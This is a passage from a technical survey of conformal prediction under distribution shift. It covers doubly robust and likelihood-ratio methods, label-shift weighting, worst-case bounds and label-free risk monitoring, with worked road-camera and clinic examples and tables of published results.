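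*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* combines the two routes. Its estimate of target coverage is

(target average of m(λ, x)) + (source average of w(x) · (covered − m(λ, x))),

where "covered" is 1 if the true label's score is at or below λ and 0 otherwise. The second part uses source labels to correct the model's mistakes. If m is right, those corrections average zero whatever the weights. If the weights are right, they remove the error in m. The operator chooses the smallest λ for which the estimate reaches 1 − α.

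In the road example, the threshold that covers 97% of day images and 83.5% of night images has a true target coverage of 86.2%. The weights are again 0.625 and 2.5, and m predicts coverage correctly for day images but predicts 90% for night images.

| Estimate | Target coverage | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage model alone | 91.4% | 5.2 points |
| Weights alone | 90.3% | 4.1 points |
| Both combined | 88.2% | 2.0 points |

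The combined estimate is still too high because both parts are wrong about night images. Its error is the product of their errors there, 0.2 × 1.5 × 6.5 points. In general, the method's shortfall in coverage is at most a constant times the product of the two estimation errors, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. The guarantee is therefore approximate in finite samples, which is unavoidable when both quantities are unknown. In the simulations, the method's coverage averaged the intended 90%, while weighted conformal prediction exceeded its target by more than seven points because its intervals were so wide.

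*Multiply Robust Conformal Risk Control with Coarsened Data* (Paul, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) applies this idea to conformal risk control (CRC). CRC needs an estimate that is monotone in λ, but the combined estimate can fall as λ rises because its formula subtracts w · m, which grows with λ. The bound in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* could handle a non-monotone estimate, but only with a safety margin that shrinks like 1/√n.

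Paul and colleagues instead use separate data to find a preliminary threshold, λ₀, and replace m(λ, x) with m(λ₀, x) throughout. Only the "covered" term then depends on λ, and it never decreases as λ increases. They also add CRC's usual allowance for the unseen example. If the ratio is correct, coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size. If the coverage model is correct instead, the shortfall in coverage is proportional to the weight error and shrinks at the rate 1/√n.

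They tested four methods on simulated data with 100 calibration points and a 90% target, using deliberately bad estimates where the table says "wrong".

| Method | Ratio right, coverage model wrong | Ratio wrong, coverage model right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | 87.9% | 65.8% | 87.9% |
| Coverage model alone | 33.7% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Combined estimate | 87.6% | 89.5% | 88.6% |
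| Combined estimate with CRC | 93.2% | 95.5% | 94.8% |

Weighted conformal prediction with the true ratio should have an average coverage of at least 90%, so the version in this test may have left out the new example's weight. More importantly, the results have no column for the case where both estimates are wrong, which is the normal case with images. The only guarantee then is that the two errors multiply, so the combined error is smaller than either one if both are small.

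The term "multiply robust" is used when data go missing in stages, as in a medical study where patients can drop out after each visit. A study with two intermediate visits before the final outcome has three stages, whereas the road camera example has only one. The leading error in the study vanishes if one of the two estimates is right at every stage, which can happen in 2³ = 8 ways.

The operator can also build the correction into the weights. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives a method for deciding when to rely on a model's prediction while limiting the resulting loss. Its guarantee is exact with known weights but only asymptotic with estimated ones. The guarantee becomes doubly robust if the weights also satisfy a balance condition, which requires the weighted average of the predicted loss over the source to equal its plain average over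 the target. The two m terms in the combined formula then cancel, leaving the ordinary weighted estimate.

Bai and Jin used estimated weights to keep the loss under control in a drug-discovery test. But the artificial shift was mild, since no molecule's true weight was more than twice another's.

### Learning a threshold for each input

*Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani et al., 2025) avoids estimating the ratio. Its method, LR-QR, replaces the single threshold λ with a function h(x) that gives each input its own threshold. It starts from quantile regression, which penalises a threshold that is too low more than one that is too high. For α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 for a threshold one unit below the true label's score and 0.1 for a threshold one unit above it. The constant threshold with the lowest average loss is the 90% quantile of these scores.

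Now let h vary with x. At the minimum, no small change to h can lower the average cost. If the permitted changes include raising h in proportion to some function g(x), this requires

source average of g(x) · (covered − (1 − α)) = 0.

Setting g equal to the likelihood ratio w in the equation gives target coverage of exactly 1 − α. Quantile regression would therefore achieve this coverage if its function class included w, but nobody knows whether it does, and a very large class would overfit the calibration set.

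LR-QR therefore adds a penalty that pulls a multiple of h, written βh, towards w. The squared distance between them is

source average of (βh − w)² = β² · (source average of h²) − 2β · (target average of h) + a constant.

The target average appears because weighting the source distribution by w gives the target distribution. The operator can compute both averages from unlabelled images, and the constant does not affect where the minimum occurs, so the operator never needs to know w. With unlimited data and a function class that includes w, any remaining distance between βh and w can only raise coverage.

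With finite data, the lower bound on coverage is reduced by terms that vanish as the samples grow, and by another that reflects how far w is from the nearest permitted function, a distance the operator cannot measure.

Joshi and colleagues tested LR-QR on the RxRx1 cell images, which come from 51 laboratory experiments; the task is to recognise which of 1,339 treatments was used. They took each of 14 experiments in turn as the target and used the other 13 as the source. The table gives the average distance from 90% coverage, in either direction.

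| Method | Average distance from 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 5.36 points |
| Worst-case method for bounded shifts | 5.25 points |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 4.03 points |
| Doubly robust method | 2.62 points |
| LR-QR | 1.56 points |

Estimated weights removed only a quarter of the original error, while LR-QR removed about 70% with sets of similar size. The averages do not show how often coverage fell below 90%, and a shortfall matters more for safety than coverage slightly above 90%.

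LR-QR also came closest to the target coverage when predicting crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 127 variables. The source data were communities where a given racial group's share of the population was at or below the median, and the target data were the rest. If that share is one of the model's inputs, the source and target do not overlap, so the likelihood ratio does not exist. In that case LR-QR extrapolated successfully, but the theorem does not explain the result.

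### Certify or refuse

None of these methods gives the operator a finite-sample guarantee when the ratio is unknown, and knowing an upper limit on the ratio does not always make one possible. Liu and colleagues studied systems that may decline to answer, but must answer at least a share β of target questions and get at most a share α of those answers wrong. They prove that no procedure works uniformly if the operator knows only that the ratio never exceeds some limit of 2 or more. For α = β = ½ and any sample size, there is a case where the system could safely answer 75% of the questions, but every valid procedure fails to certify the system at least half the time.

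A variant of the two-worlds argument shows the difficulty, though it is not their proof. In this variant, there are so many possible images that none ever appears twice, and a classifier is wrong on half of them, without any pattern. In one world, the new road produces a random half of the images, each with twice its probability on the old road. In the other, it produces only the images the classifier gets wrong. Covariate shift holds in both worlds and no weight exceeds 2. The error rate is 50% in the first and 100% in the second, but the operator's data look the same in both because no new image matches a labelled old one.

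Liu and colleagues restore a guarantee with a stratified model. The operator divides the inputs into K groups before seeing the data and assumes that the weight is constant within each group. Day and night images were an example with K = 2. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Split the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data into two blocks each.
2. Use one block of each to estimate the group weights by counting, and compute a bound on their error.
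3. On the other source block, test whether the weighted risk of each policy is low enough to leave room for that error.
4. On the other target block, test whether the policy answers enough questions. This needs neither labels nor weights.
5. Certify a policy that passes both tests, or refuse if there is none.

The audit of the procedure covered 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs in each. The version with known weights certified a policy in 583 settings, and the version with estimated weights did so in only 8. Neither ever certified a policy that broke the limits. A method that treated its estimates as exact issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, with a statistically significant excess of false certificates in 662.

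Eight settings provide only weak evidence that the estimated-weight version is safe, but in a separate simulation all 16,297 certificates it issued were correct. It is clearer that this version needs more examples. In one setting, the known-weight version always certified with 16,384 examples, while the estimated-weight version needed 1,048,576. The two versions also differ in other details, so estimating the weights may not explain the whole factor of 64. With about a million examples, the estimated-weight version certified in every run with 4 groups, in 72% of runs with 8 groups, and in no runs with 16 groups.

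The guarantee also fails if the weights vary within a group in a way related to the errors. Liu and colleagues constructed such cases, and the procedure issued false certificates without any warning.

In the test on news questions mentioned earlier, the system had to answer at least 60% of the questions with at most 10% of its answers wrong. The procedure refused to issue a certificate in all 2,000 runs, 1,000 for each of two language models. Judging by the target labels, which were checked later, it was right to refuse. At a 10% error rate, the models could have answered only about 5% and 21% of the questions, so more data would not have helped. For the weaker model, the method that ignored estimation error issued a certificate in 99.9% of runs, although 28% of the answers were wrong.

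### Dividing the unlabelled images

An operator who wants both adaptation and estimated weights has three uses for unlabelled images from the new road, and each should have its own block. With 3,000 new images, 1,000 calibration images and a further supply of unlabelled old images, the procedure could be:

1. Divide the new images into three blocks taken on different days.
2. Adapt the classifier on block 1 and freeze it.
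3. Train the domain classifier on block 2 and on old images outside the calibration set. Set any cap on the weights, then freeze them.
4. Use block 3 to test the weights. The weighted calibration images should match this block in their share of night images, average entropy and other measurable quantities.
5. If they match and the effective sample size is adequate, re-score the calibration set through the adapted classifier and choose one threshold with the weighted rule.
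6. If they do not match, refuse to certify, or repeat step 3 with new images for both training and testing.

The separation between blocks 1 and 2 matters when the domain classifier uses the adapted network's features. Adaptation may have made the images in block 1 look more like source images than later images will, and the weights would then describe block 1 instead of the new road. Keeping the calibration images out of step 3 stops a flexible domain classifier from memorising that they belong to the old road and weighting them accordingly. The bound in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* requires this separation, which uses up no labels because step 3 needs only inputs.

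Comparing the weighted calibration set with block 3 can expose mistakes that the effective sample size does not. With the wrong weights of 0.625 and 2.5, night images make up 50% of the weighted calibration set, but they are about 80% of block 3. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, comparing average entropy would probably have revealed the flattened weights. Matching averages are necessary but not sufficient, because the weights can still be wrong about something the operator did not measure. An operator who keeps adjusting the domain classifier until it passes on the same block is fitting it to that block, so each new attempt needs fresh images.

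Once the classifier and the weights are fixed, the weighted rule keeps the average miss rate at or below α on the distribution that those weights describe. Under covariate shift, the miss rate on the new road can exceed that level by at most Δ_w · Δ_s. The operator can allow for this by lowering α. For instance, if the miss rates of different inputs at the chosen threshold span at most 3 points and the weight error is at most 0.6, the excess is at most 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 points, so running the rule at 9.1% keeps the average miss rate at or below 10%. The calibration labels give some support for the figure of 3 points, but the 0.6 remains an assumption even if the weights pass every test on block 3.

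## Guarantees under label shift and bounded shift

The weights in the last two sections depend only on the input, so they can correct a covariate shift but not the shift at the flu clinic. Patients with the same symptoms have flu more often in winter than in June, and reweighting the calibration data by symptoms does not change how often patients with those symptoms had flu. The clinic can still get a guarantee from unlabelled records if it assumes label shift. Other guarantees assume that the new data is some mixture of known groups, or that the shift is below a certain size.

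### Recovering the class frequencies

Under label shift, a classifier makes the same mistakes within each class on the source and the target. Suppose the clinic's classifier diagnoses flu in 90% of patients who have it and in 10% of those who don't. If a share q of winter patients have flu, the share of flu diagnoses is

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q).

The clinic can count diagnoses without knowing who is ill. If 74% of the diagnoses are flu, then q = 0.64/0.8 = 80%. The EM procedure gave the same answer earlier, but it needed correct probabilities. This calculation needs only the two diagnosis rates, which the clinic can measure on its labelled source patients.

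With more classes, the operator needs the confusion matrix. Its entry Cᵢⱼ is the share of source examples that belong to class j and receive prediction i. Write μᵢ for the share of target inputs with prediction i, and w(j) for the target frequency of class j divided by its source frequency. Then

μᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ · w(j).

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, solve these equations for the weights. If half of the clinic's source patients had flu, the equations are

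0.45 · w(flu) + 0.05 · w(no flu) = 0.74,

0.05 · w(flu) + 0.45 · w(no flu) = 0.26,

and the weights are 1.6 and 0.4.

A weak classifier makes the estimate of q very sensitive to noise. With 1,000 winter patients, sampling error in the share diagnosed with flu gives the estimate a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. This would rise to about 16 points if the classifier diagnosed flu in 55% of flu patients and 45% of the others. If the two rates were equal, the diagnoses would contain no information about q.

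According to *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025), estimating the new label proportions is well-posed only if the classes' input distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. Even a perfect analysis of the inputs can't remove this requirement. The confusion matrix can fail even when the condition holds, for example if the classifier never predicts one of the classes. Averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its top predictions may help, and Podkopaev and Ramdas did this in their experiments.

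### Weighting calibration examples by class

The weighted rule for covariate shift now works with classes in place of inputs. For each candidate label y, it takes the smallest λ for which

(total weight of calibration examples with scores ≤ λ) ≥ (1 − α) · (Σᵢ w(yᵢ) + w(y)).

The new patient's class is unknown, so the rule tests each label with the threshold that would be right if that label were true.

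Suppose the clinic wants a miss rate of at most 5% and has 500 calibration patients with flu and 500 without. The unweighted threshold misses 8% of flu patients and 2% of the others, so its winter miss rate is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 2% = 6.8%. When the rule tests the label "flu", the missed calibration patients can have a total weight of at most 48.5. A threshold that misses 28 flu patients and 7 others qualifies because their total weight is 47.6. If those rates held for new patients, the winter miss rate would be 4.8%.

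Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that average coverage is at least 1 − α if the weights are correct. They prove the same for estimated weights only in the limit of large samples. They tested the rule on wine ratings, changing the shares of three quality grades from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Coverage was well below the target without weights, closely matched it with the true weights, and was slightly lower with estimated ones.

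The clinic could avoid estimating weights by calibrating each class separately. Under label shift, the scores within a class keep their distribution, so this gives an exact finite-sample guarantee whatever the class frequencies. But each class needs its own calibration examples. At α = 0.1, a class with fewer than nine is included in every prediction set. In a simulation with three classes and a shift, separate thresholds and class weights gave sets of similar size with about 350 calibration examples, but separate thresholds gave larger sets with about 100.

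### A guarantee for most calibration sets

A high-probability guarantee has to allow for errors in the weights. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) computes a confidence interval for every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted-class share. It solves the equations with these intervals instead of single numbers, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Park and colleagues' method for covariate shift can then choose a λ that is safe for any weights within those limits.

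For example, suppose the clinic knows only that its classifier detects between 87% and 93% of flu cases, wrongly diagnoses flu in between 7% and 13% of patients without it, and diagnoses flu in between 71% and 77% of all winter patients. The share of winter patients with flu then lies between 72.5% and 87.5%, and the weight for flu lies between 1.45 and 1.75.

The number of intervals grows quickly with the number of classes. Ten classes require 110 intervals, and all must hold at once, so each needs a very high confidence level. If the classifier is too weak on some class, the procedure may have to divide by an interval that includes zero, in which case it returns no weights.

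Si and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with 26,000 to 67,200 labelled source examples each, and it kept the miss rate within the limit on all of them. On heart-disease records, where the more common class fell from 94% to 64% of cases, a version that treated the estimated weights as exact violated the guarantee. The only other method that always met the guarantee used a conservative bound on the loss and usually gave larger sets. When the shift was small, allowing for error in the weights could enlarge the sets as much as the weighting shrank them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method and the conservative alternative gave sets of similar size when one class rose from 10% to 18%.

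### Applying the label-shift correction to the wrong shift

Prior correction of the outputs is exact under label shift if the source probabilities are right, but not under covariate shift. The probability of a class given an input is proportional to the frequency of the class times the probability of the input within that class. Label shift changes only the class frequencies, so correcting for them is enough. Under covariate shift, both factors change but their effects cancel after renormalising, so correcting for only one introduces an error.

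If the operator fits a mistaken output correction on separate data and calibrates with the right weights, the mistake changes only the size of the sets, as with any other bad adaptation. Using class weights for a covariate shift is more dangerous. Suppose only vans and lorries pass the road camera, in equal numbers by day and by night, and the classifier mistakes vans for lorries as often as lorries for vans. On the darker road it makes more mistakes but still predicts each class half the time. The estimated class weights are therefore 1, so the threshold does not change and the miss rate is 25%.

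Label shift can also fail at the clinic. Suppose a new cold virus gives 58% of patients without flu the first symptom pattern, up from 10%, while the share of patients with flu stays at 50%. The classifier then makes 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 58% = 74% flu diagnoses, exactly as before, and the clinic concludes that 80% of its patients have flu. If each prediction set contains only the classifier's diagnosis, the clinic expects to miss 10% of patients, but misses

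0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 58% = 34%.

### Unknown mixtures of groups

Label shift treats each class as a group whose share can change. The same idea works for other groups, such as day and night images, if each group keeps its own distribution of inputs and labels. For this setting, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, choose the smallest λ for which

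Σₖ vₖ · Nₖ(λ) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Here vₖ is the share of group k in the target, nₖ is its number of calibration examples, and Nₖ(λ) is the number of those with scores at or below λ. On the new road, the threshold found earlier, which misses 16 of 800 day images and 23 of 200 night images, just qualifies:

0.2 × 784/801 + 0.8 × 177/201 = 90.02%.

The operator has to estimate the shares vₖ. One version of the method trains a classifier to recognise the groups and averages its probabilities over the unlabelled target inputs. The guarantee for this version requires the average to equal the true share for every possible mixture. This is a strict requirement, although Wang and colleagues call it "an easy to satisfy assumption". If all the images from a road were taken at night, the average probability of night must be 100%, so the classifier must be certain about every night image. The same applies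 to day images, so the groups cannot overlap.

When the groups overlap, the average predicted probability is a biased estimate of a group's share. Suppose the group classifier gives 90% of night images and 10% of day images a 0.9 probability of "night", and gives the rest 0.1. On a road with 80% night images, its average is 69%. The confusion-matrix equations would recover the 80%, because the groups here behave like classes under label shift.

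The experiments used groups that are easy to tell apart. Wang and colleagues divided part of ImageNet into 26 groups of three related classes and drew 100 random mixtures, most dominated by a few groups. The averaging version and a version that used only each new image's group probabilities reached the 95% target on every mixture, while ordinary split conformal prediction fell short on some. The method is slightly too cautious when groups are small. With about 75 calibration images per group, a threshold must cover 96.3% of them to satisfy the rule.

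Another version needs no group labels. For each new image, it keeps the 10% of calibration images whose internal features are most similar and gives the closest ones the most weight. The method reached the target on most of the mixtures, but no theorem supports it.

All these versions fail if the data within a group changes, for example because nights on the new road are rainier. The electric van is a worse case because it belongs to no source group.

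### Preparing for every nearby distribution

An operator who does not know which groups will change can choose a threshold that is safe for every distribution within some distance of the source. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues developed such a method in *Robust Validation* (2024). According to Wang and colleagues, it estimates which shifts would make the scores large and guarantees coverage under those shifts.

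The cost depends heavily on how the operator measures distance. One measure is the variance V of the likelihood ratio for input-label pairs, taken over the source. If the source miss rate is β, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the target miss rate to

β + √(V · β(1 − β)).

For the road, V is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² − 1 = 2.25. Total variation, another measure, is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, or 0.6 for the road. Coverage can fall by at most the total variation. The table compares these limits with those that use the largest likelihood ratio or the full set of weights.

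| What the operator knows about the shift | Highest possible miss rate at the old threshold | Source miss rate that guarantees 10% on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation is at most 0.6 | 70% | None |
| Variance of the ratio is at most 2.25 | 55% | 0.4% |
| The ratio never exceeds 4 | 40% | 2.5% |
| The exact weights | 25% | 3.9% in the earlier example |

With 1,000 calibration images, the variance limit allows four misses, compared with 39 when the operator knows the weights. The sets must be large because they also have to cover shifts towards the hardest images, even though the new road may not produce such a shift.

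Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they adapted the worst-case idea to groups by calibrating for the hardest group. Coverage met the 95% target on all 100 mixtures but was far above it.

Unlabelled data do not determine how large the neighbourhood should be. Under covariate shift, the operator could estimate V from the inputs, but using the weights directly would give smaller sets. If the label probabilities may also have changed, the inputs give only a lower bound on V. With the electric vans, V is infinite, so no finite limit on V would have been large enough.

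### Optimal-transport bounds on lost coverage

Correia and Louizos try to measure the shift in the scores instead of assuming a limit on it. Their weighting method, described earlier, comes from bounding the average gap, which is the absolute difference between source and target coverage, averaged over all error levels. Write F_S(s) for the share of true-label scores at or below s on the source, and F_T(s) for the same share on the target. Their bound is

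average gap ≤ source average of |F_S(s) − F_T(s)| ≤ M · W₁,

where M is the highest density of the source scores. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport, the smallest average distance that the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

F_T depends on the target labels, so the label-free version of the bound uses the lowest and highest scores for each image instead. If F_min and F_max are the corresponding shares for these extremes, then F_max ≤ F_T ≤ F_min at every score, and

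average gap ≤ ½ · source average of (|F_S − F_max| + |F_S − F_min| + F_min − F_max).

Under any shift, coverage at a threshold λ lies between F_max, the share of target images whose prediction set contains every label, and F_min, the share whose set is non-empty. Because these bounds allow for any shift, they cannot narrow down coverage much at a particular threshold. At λ = 0.70, the road classifier never includes more than three of its 20 labels, so F_max is zero. If 98% of the sets are non-empty, the unlabelled scores limit coverage only to between 0% and 98%.

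Averaging over all error levels helps only a little. On ImageNet-C photographs with the strongest Gaussian noise, the bound was 45 points after reweighting, and the actual gap was 38. The average gap cannot exceed 50 points, its value when every set misses. These figures also leave out sampling error, and allowing for it adds about 16 points at 90% confidence with 300 images each from source and target. On iWildCam, the average gap was only 13 points before any correction.

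The weighting method is a heuristic motivated by the bound. The earlier version of the bound, which uses guesses in place of the extremes, gives smaller values that may not be true bounds. The table shows coverage and set size at a 90% target and includes a likelihood ratio estimated from the model's outputs for comparison.

| Method | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, medium severity |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6% / 24 | 58.7% / 3 |
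| Estimated likelihood ratio | 80.3% / 26 | 71.7% / 13 |
| Optimal transport, extremes | 85.2% / 38 | 89.4% / 72 |
| Optimal transport, guesses | 88.2% / 46 | 93.5% / 123 |
| Calibration on labelled target data | 90.0% / 52 | 89.9% / 80 |

Both versions recovered much of the lost coverage, although neither could guarantee it. At the lowest severity, the version with guesses covered more than necessary, reaching 94.8% with 29 labels per set when 11 would have been enough. The method needs few unlabelled images. On iWildCam with 1,000 calibration examples, the version with extremes reduced the average gap from 13.9 to 8.5 points with 30 target images and to 7.2 with 300. Using 3,000 did not reduce it further.

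### Treating predictions as labels

Instead of reweighting source examples, an operator can calibrate on the target images themselves, with the classifier's top predictions as pseudo-labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* bounds the coverage this loses. It uses the margin, which is the logit of the true label minus the largest other logit, and scores each label by its negative margin. The theorem makes three assumptions:

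- Moving an input by one unit changes the margin by at most L.
- Class frequencies are the same in the source and the target.
- Within each class, inputs have moved by a limited distance.

Coverage on the target is then at least

1 − α − R − L · d.

R is the source loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and falls to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to 1. The distance d is the Wasserstein distance between source and target inputs of the same class, averaged over classes.

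The bound holds because the sets contain the predicted label at least 1 − α of the time, so they can miss the true label more often than α only when the prediction is wrong. The source loss R limits how often predictions are wrong on the source, and L · d limits how much that rate can rise on the target. With α = 10%, R = 8% and L · d = 10%, the bound guarantees 72% coverage.

A more basic problem with calibrating on predictions is that the sets contain at most one label, apart from ties. The predicted label never scores above zero, so the threshold is at most zero, and no other label scores below zero. Coverage therefore cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy, and the method fails when the operator needs larger sets.

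A modified method replaces the prediction with a random label wherever the classifier's entropy is high, which raises the threshold. The operator chooses the entropy cut-off on labelled source data, so the method needs no target labels. Coverage is never lower than with predictions alone, but the theorem does not guarantee that it reaches 1 − α. The table gives coverage and set size for a target coverage of 80%, after changes in image appearance and added noise.

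| Calibration | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | 24% / 0.4 | 52% / 0.9 | 56% / 5.0 |
| Predictions | 33% / 0.8 | 49% / 0.8 | 26% / 0.8 |
| Predictions, random where uncertain | 53% / 2.3 | 91% / 3.8 | 86% / 24.6 |
| Quadratic ECP | 62% / 3.1 | 61% / 1.2 | 84% / 20.5 |
| Target labels | 80% / 5.5 | 80% / 2.3 | 80% / 17.1 |

On CIFAR-100, calibrating on predictions was much worse than keeping the source threshold. Random labels helped on all three datasets, but coverage ranged from 27 points below the target to 11 points above it, and the operator could not have known from the unlabelled data whether it would be too low or too high.

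The paper also considers adding a fixed safety margin, τ, to the threshold. The lower bound on coverage improves as τ grows, but the paper's formula for τ contains the classifier's loss on the target. In the experiment, that loss came from labelled target images, so the result only illustrates what a well-chosen margin could do.

For photographs, the Wasserstein term is often too large to be useful. Suppose an image has a million pixel values between 0 and 1. Brightening each by 0.01 is barely visible but moves the image a distance of 10. Even if L were only 0.1, L · d would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

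The operator can measure R on labelled source images and estimate L from the network, but cannot measure d without knowing the classes of the target images. The distance between all source inputs and all target inputs gives only a lower bound on d. Suppose vans and lorries are equally common, and every van on the new road looks like a lorry on the old road, and vice versa. The overall distribution of images is unchanged, so the measured distance is zero, but the classifier is now wrong about nearly every vehicle it used to recognise.

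## Monitoring without labels and auditing with a few

If a classifier mistakes every van for a lorry, the error may be undetectable from unlabelled images, but ten labelled images from the new road would probably reveal it. The operator may be able to get such labels after deployment, for example by paying someone to check a few images a day, and can use them to watch for a rise in the miss rate or to choose a new threshold. Without any labels, the operator can still run a weaker alarm.

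### An alarm for errors, not for change

An alarm that reacts to every change in the inputs would often be wrong about whether the change does harm. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, gives the example of a model that predicts income from US census data. Average inputs in Washington, DC and in South Dakota differ from those in California by similar amounts, but the model's error rate is 17.1% in California, 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota.

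Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore monitor the loss itself, using labels that arrive after the predictions. They track the running risk, which is the average expected loss over the first t target examples. Each example may come from a different distribution, so the method allows for gradual drift. It has three steps:

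1. On labelled source examples that played no part in calibration, compute an upper bound U on the source risk. The bound is too low with probability at most δ_S.
2. After each labelled target example, compute a lower bound L_t on the running risk.
3. Raise the alarm as soon as L_t exceeds U plus a tolerance chosen in advance.

The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, so with probability at least 1 − δ_T they are all correct at once, however long the monitoring continues. If the running risk never exceeds the source risk by more than the tolerance, a false alarm can happen only when a bound is wrong, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T.

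An ordinary confidence bound is unsuitable for repeated checks because it is valid only for a single planned one. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed a standard 90% bound as data arrived, more than 10% of simulated runs soon had a false alarm. An operator who kept checking forever would be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

Suppose the sets miss 10% of 1,000 labelled source images. With δ_S = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives U = 13.9%, so with a tolerance of 5 percentage points the alarm sounds once L_t exceeds 18.9%. If the miss rate on the new road is a steady 25% and δ_T is also 0.05, L_t typically passes that threshold after about 800 labels with the simplest confidence sequence in the paper. A single check planned in advance would need about 400. The operator could instead set a fixed limit of 15%, which avoids the uncertainty about the source miss rate, and the confidence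 sequence would then need about 230 labels. The alarm sounds sooner with sharper bounds that use the variance of the losses.

A long period of low risk before a shift delays the alarm. If the miss rate is 10% for the first 1,000 images and 25% afterwards, the running risk does not reach 15% until 500 images after the change. The operator can start a new test at every step and react to the first one that fires, but this weakens the guarantee, which then ensures only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps.

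In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitored prediction sets for small photographs with three levels of artificial fog. They treated a 5-point loss of coverage as harmful, and only the thickest fog consistently triggered the alarm. In another, a classifier of handwritten digits still worked on blurred digits and on digits crossed by a zigzag line, but it failed on digits shifted within the image, which to a person looks like the most harmless of the three changes.

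### Making labels go further

An operator who labels 1 image in 100 may have to wait 99 images after a change before seeing any evidence of it. Cao proves that a cleverer schedule cannot remove this wait if it depends only on past labels. For a miss rate that rises above a limit of 15% to 25%, with a false-alarm probability of at most m/1,000 in the first m images, detection takes at least about 204 images even if the operator labels every one. With a budget of 1% on safe data, the minimum rises to about 304. (These figures leave out lower-order terms.)

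Unlabelled images can shorten the time to an alarm by helping the operator decide when to request labels. In Cao's method, a shift in the inputs triggers intensive labelling, but only the labels can trigger an alarm. A second channel requests labels regardless of the inputs, in case errors rise while the images stay the same. However, a harmless change in the inputs can make the method request nearly every label.

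Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use unlabelled images to reduce the noise in the risk estimate. A second model guesses the labels, and a few true labels correct its bias. Suppose that, judged by the second model's guesses, the sets miss 20% of 5,000 unlabelled images and 22% of 100 labelled ones. Judged by the true labels, they miss 26% of those 100. The estimate is then

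20% + (26% − 22%) = 24%.

This estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the second model's guesses are, so the false-alarm guarantee needs no assumption about that model. Better guesses make the estimate more precise. The monitored classifier would be useless as the second model here, because its prediction sets almost always contain its own top label.

### An alarm without labels

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the alarm to models that adapt without target labels. It replaces the loss with a proxy computed from only the input and the current model. The main proxy is uncertainty, defined as one minus the highest class probability. The monitor flags an image when this uncertainty exceeds a cut-off.

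They mainly monitor the error of the top prediction, but the same argument works for misses. A false positive is an image that the monitor flags although the set covers its true label. A false negative is an image that it doesn't flag although the set misses. For any distribution,

miss rate = flagged − false positives + false negatives,

where each term is a share of all images. The operator can count the flags on the new road but cannot see the other two terms. The method therefore assumes that, on average over time,

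target false positives ≤ source false positives + target false negatives.

Substituting this into the first equation gives

miss rate ≥ flagged − source false positives.

The operator can estimate every term on the right-hand side, using target images for the flags and labelled source images for the false positives. A confidence sequence accounts for sampling error, and the alarm sounds when the resulting lower bound exceeds U plus the tolerance. If the assumption holds, the false-alarm guarantee is the same as with labels. For losses that can take values other than 0 and 1, the bound also contains a multiplier and is usually looser.

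The experiments covered four image streams. The limit was the source error plus 5 points, and the permitted probability of a false alarm was 20%.

| Stream | True error rate | Label-free alarm |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | Stayed within the limit | Silent |
| ImageNet with the strongest Gaussian noise | Exceeded it at once | Sounded in under 25 batches |
| Yearbook portraits from 1970 to 2013, model trained on 1930 to 1969 | Exceeded it | Sounded after a similar delay |
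| Satellite images from 2015 to 2017, model trained on 2002 to 2014 | Rose, but stayed within it | Silent |

These results held for each of the four main adaptation methods, including Tent. On the noisy photographs, 25 batches contain 800 images. When Schirmer and colleagues increased the noise gradually, the alarm that used labels sounded first and the label-free alarm soon after. Treating the average uncertainty as the error rate worked much worse. It missed the failure on the portraits and, with one adaptation method, raised a false alarm on unshifted photographs.

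Schirmer and colleagues checked their assumption using the true labels, so an operator without target labels cannot make the same check. The assumption held most of the time for adapted models but failed throughout for the unadapted model under the strongest noise.

### Why silence is not a certificate

The guarantee limits false alarms. It does not promise that the alarm will sound when the miss rate is high. Suppose that on the old road the monitor flags 12% of images, including 5% that the sets cover, and fails to flag another 3% that they miss. The miss rate is 10% and the limit is 15%. Ignoring sampling error, the monitor would respond to three possible changes as follows:

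| New road | Flagged | False positives | False negatives | True miss rate | Lower bound | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More night images | 28% | 7% | 4% | 25% | 23% | Yes, correctly |
| Harmless glare that lowers confidence | 30% | 22% | 2% | 10% | 25% | Yes, falsely |
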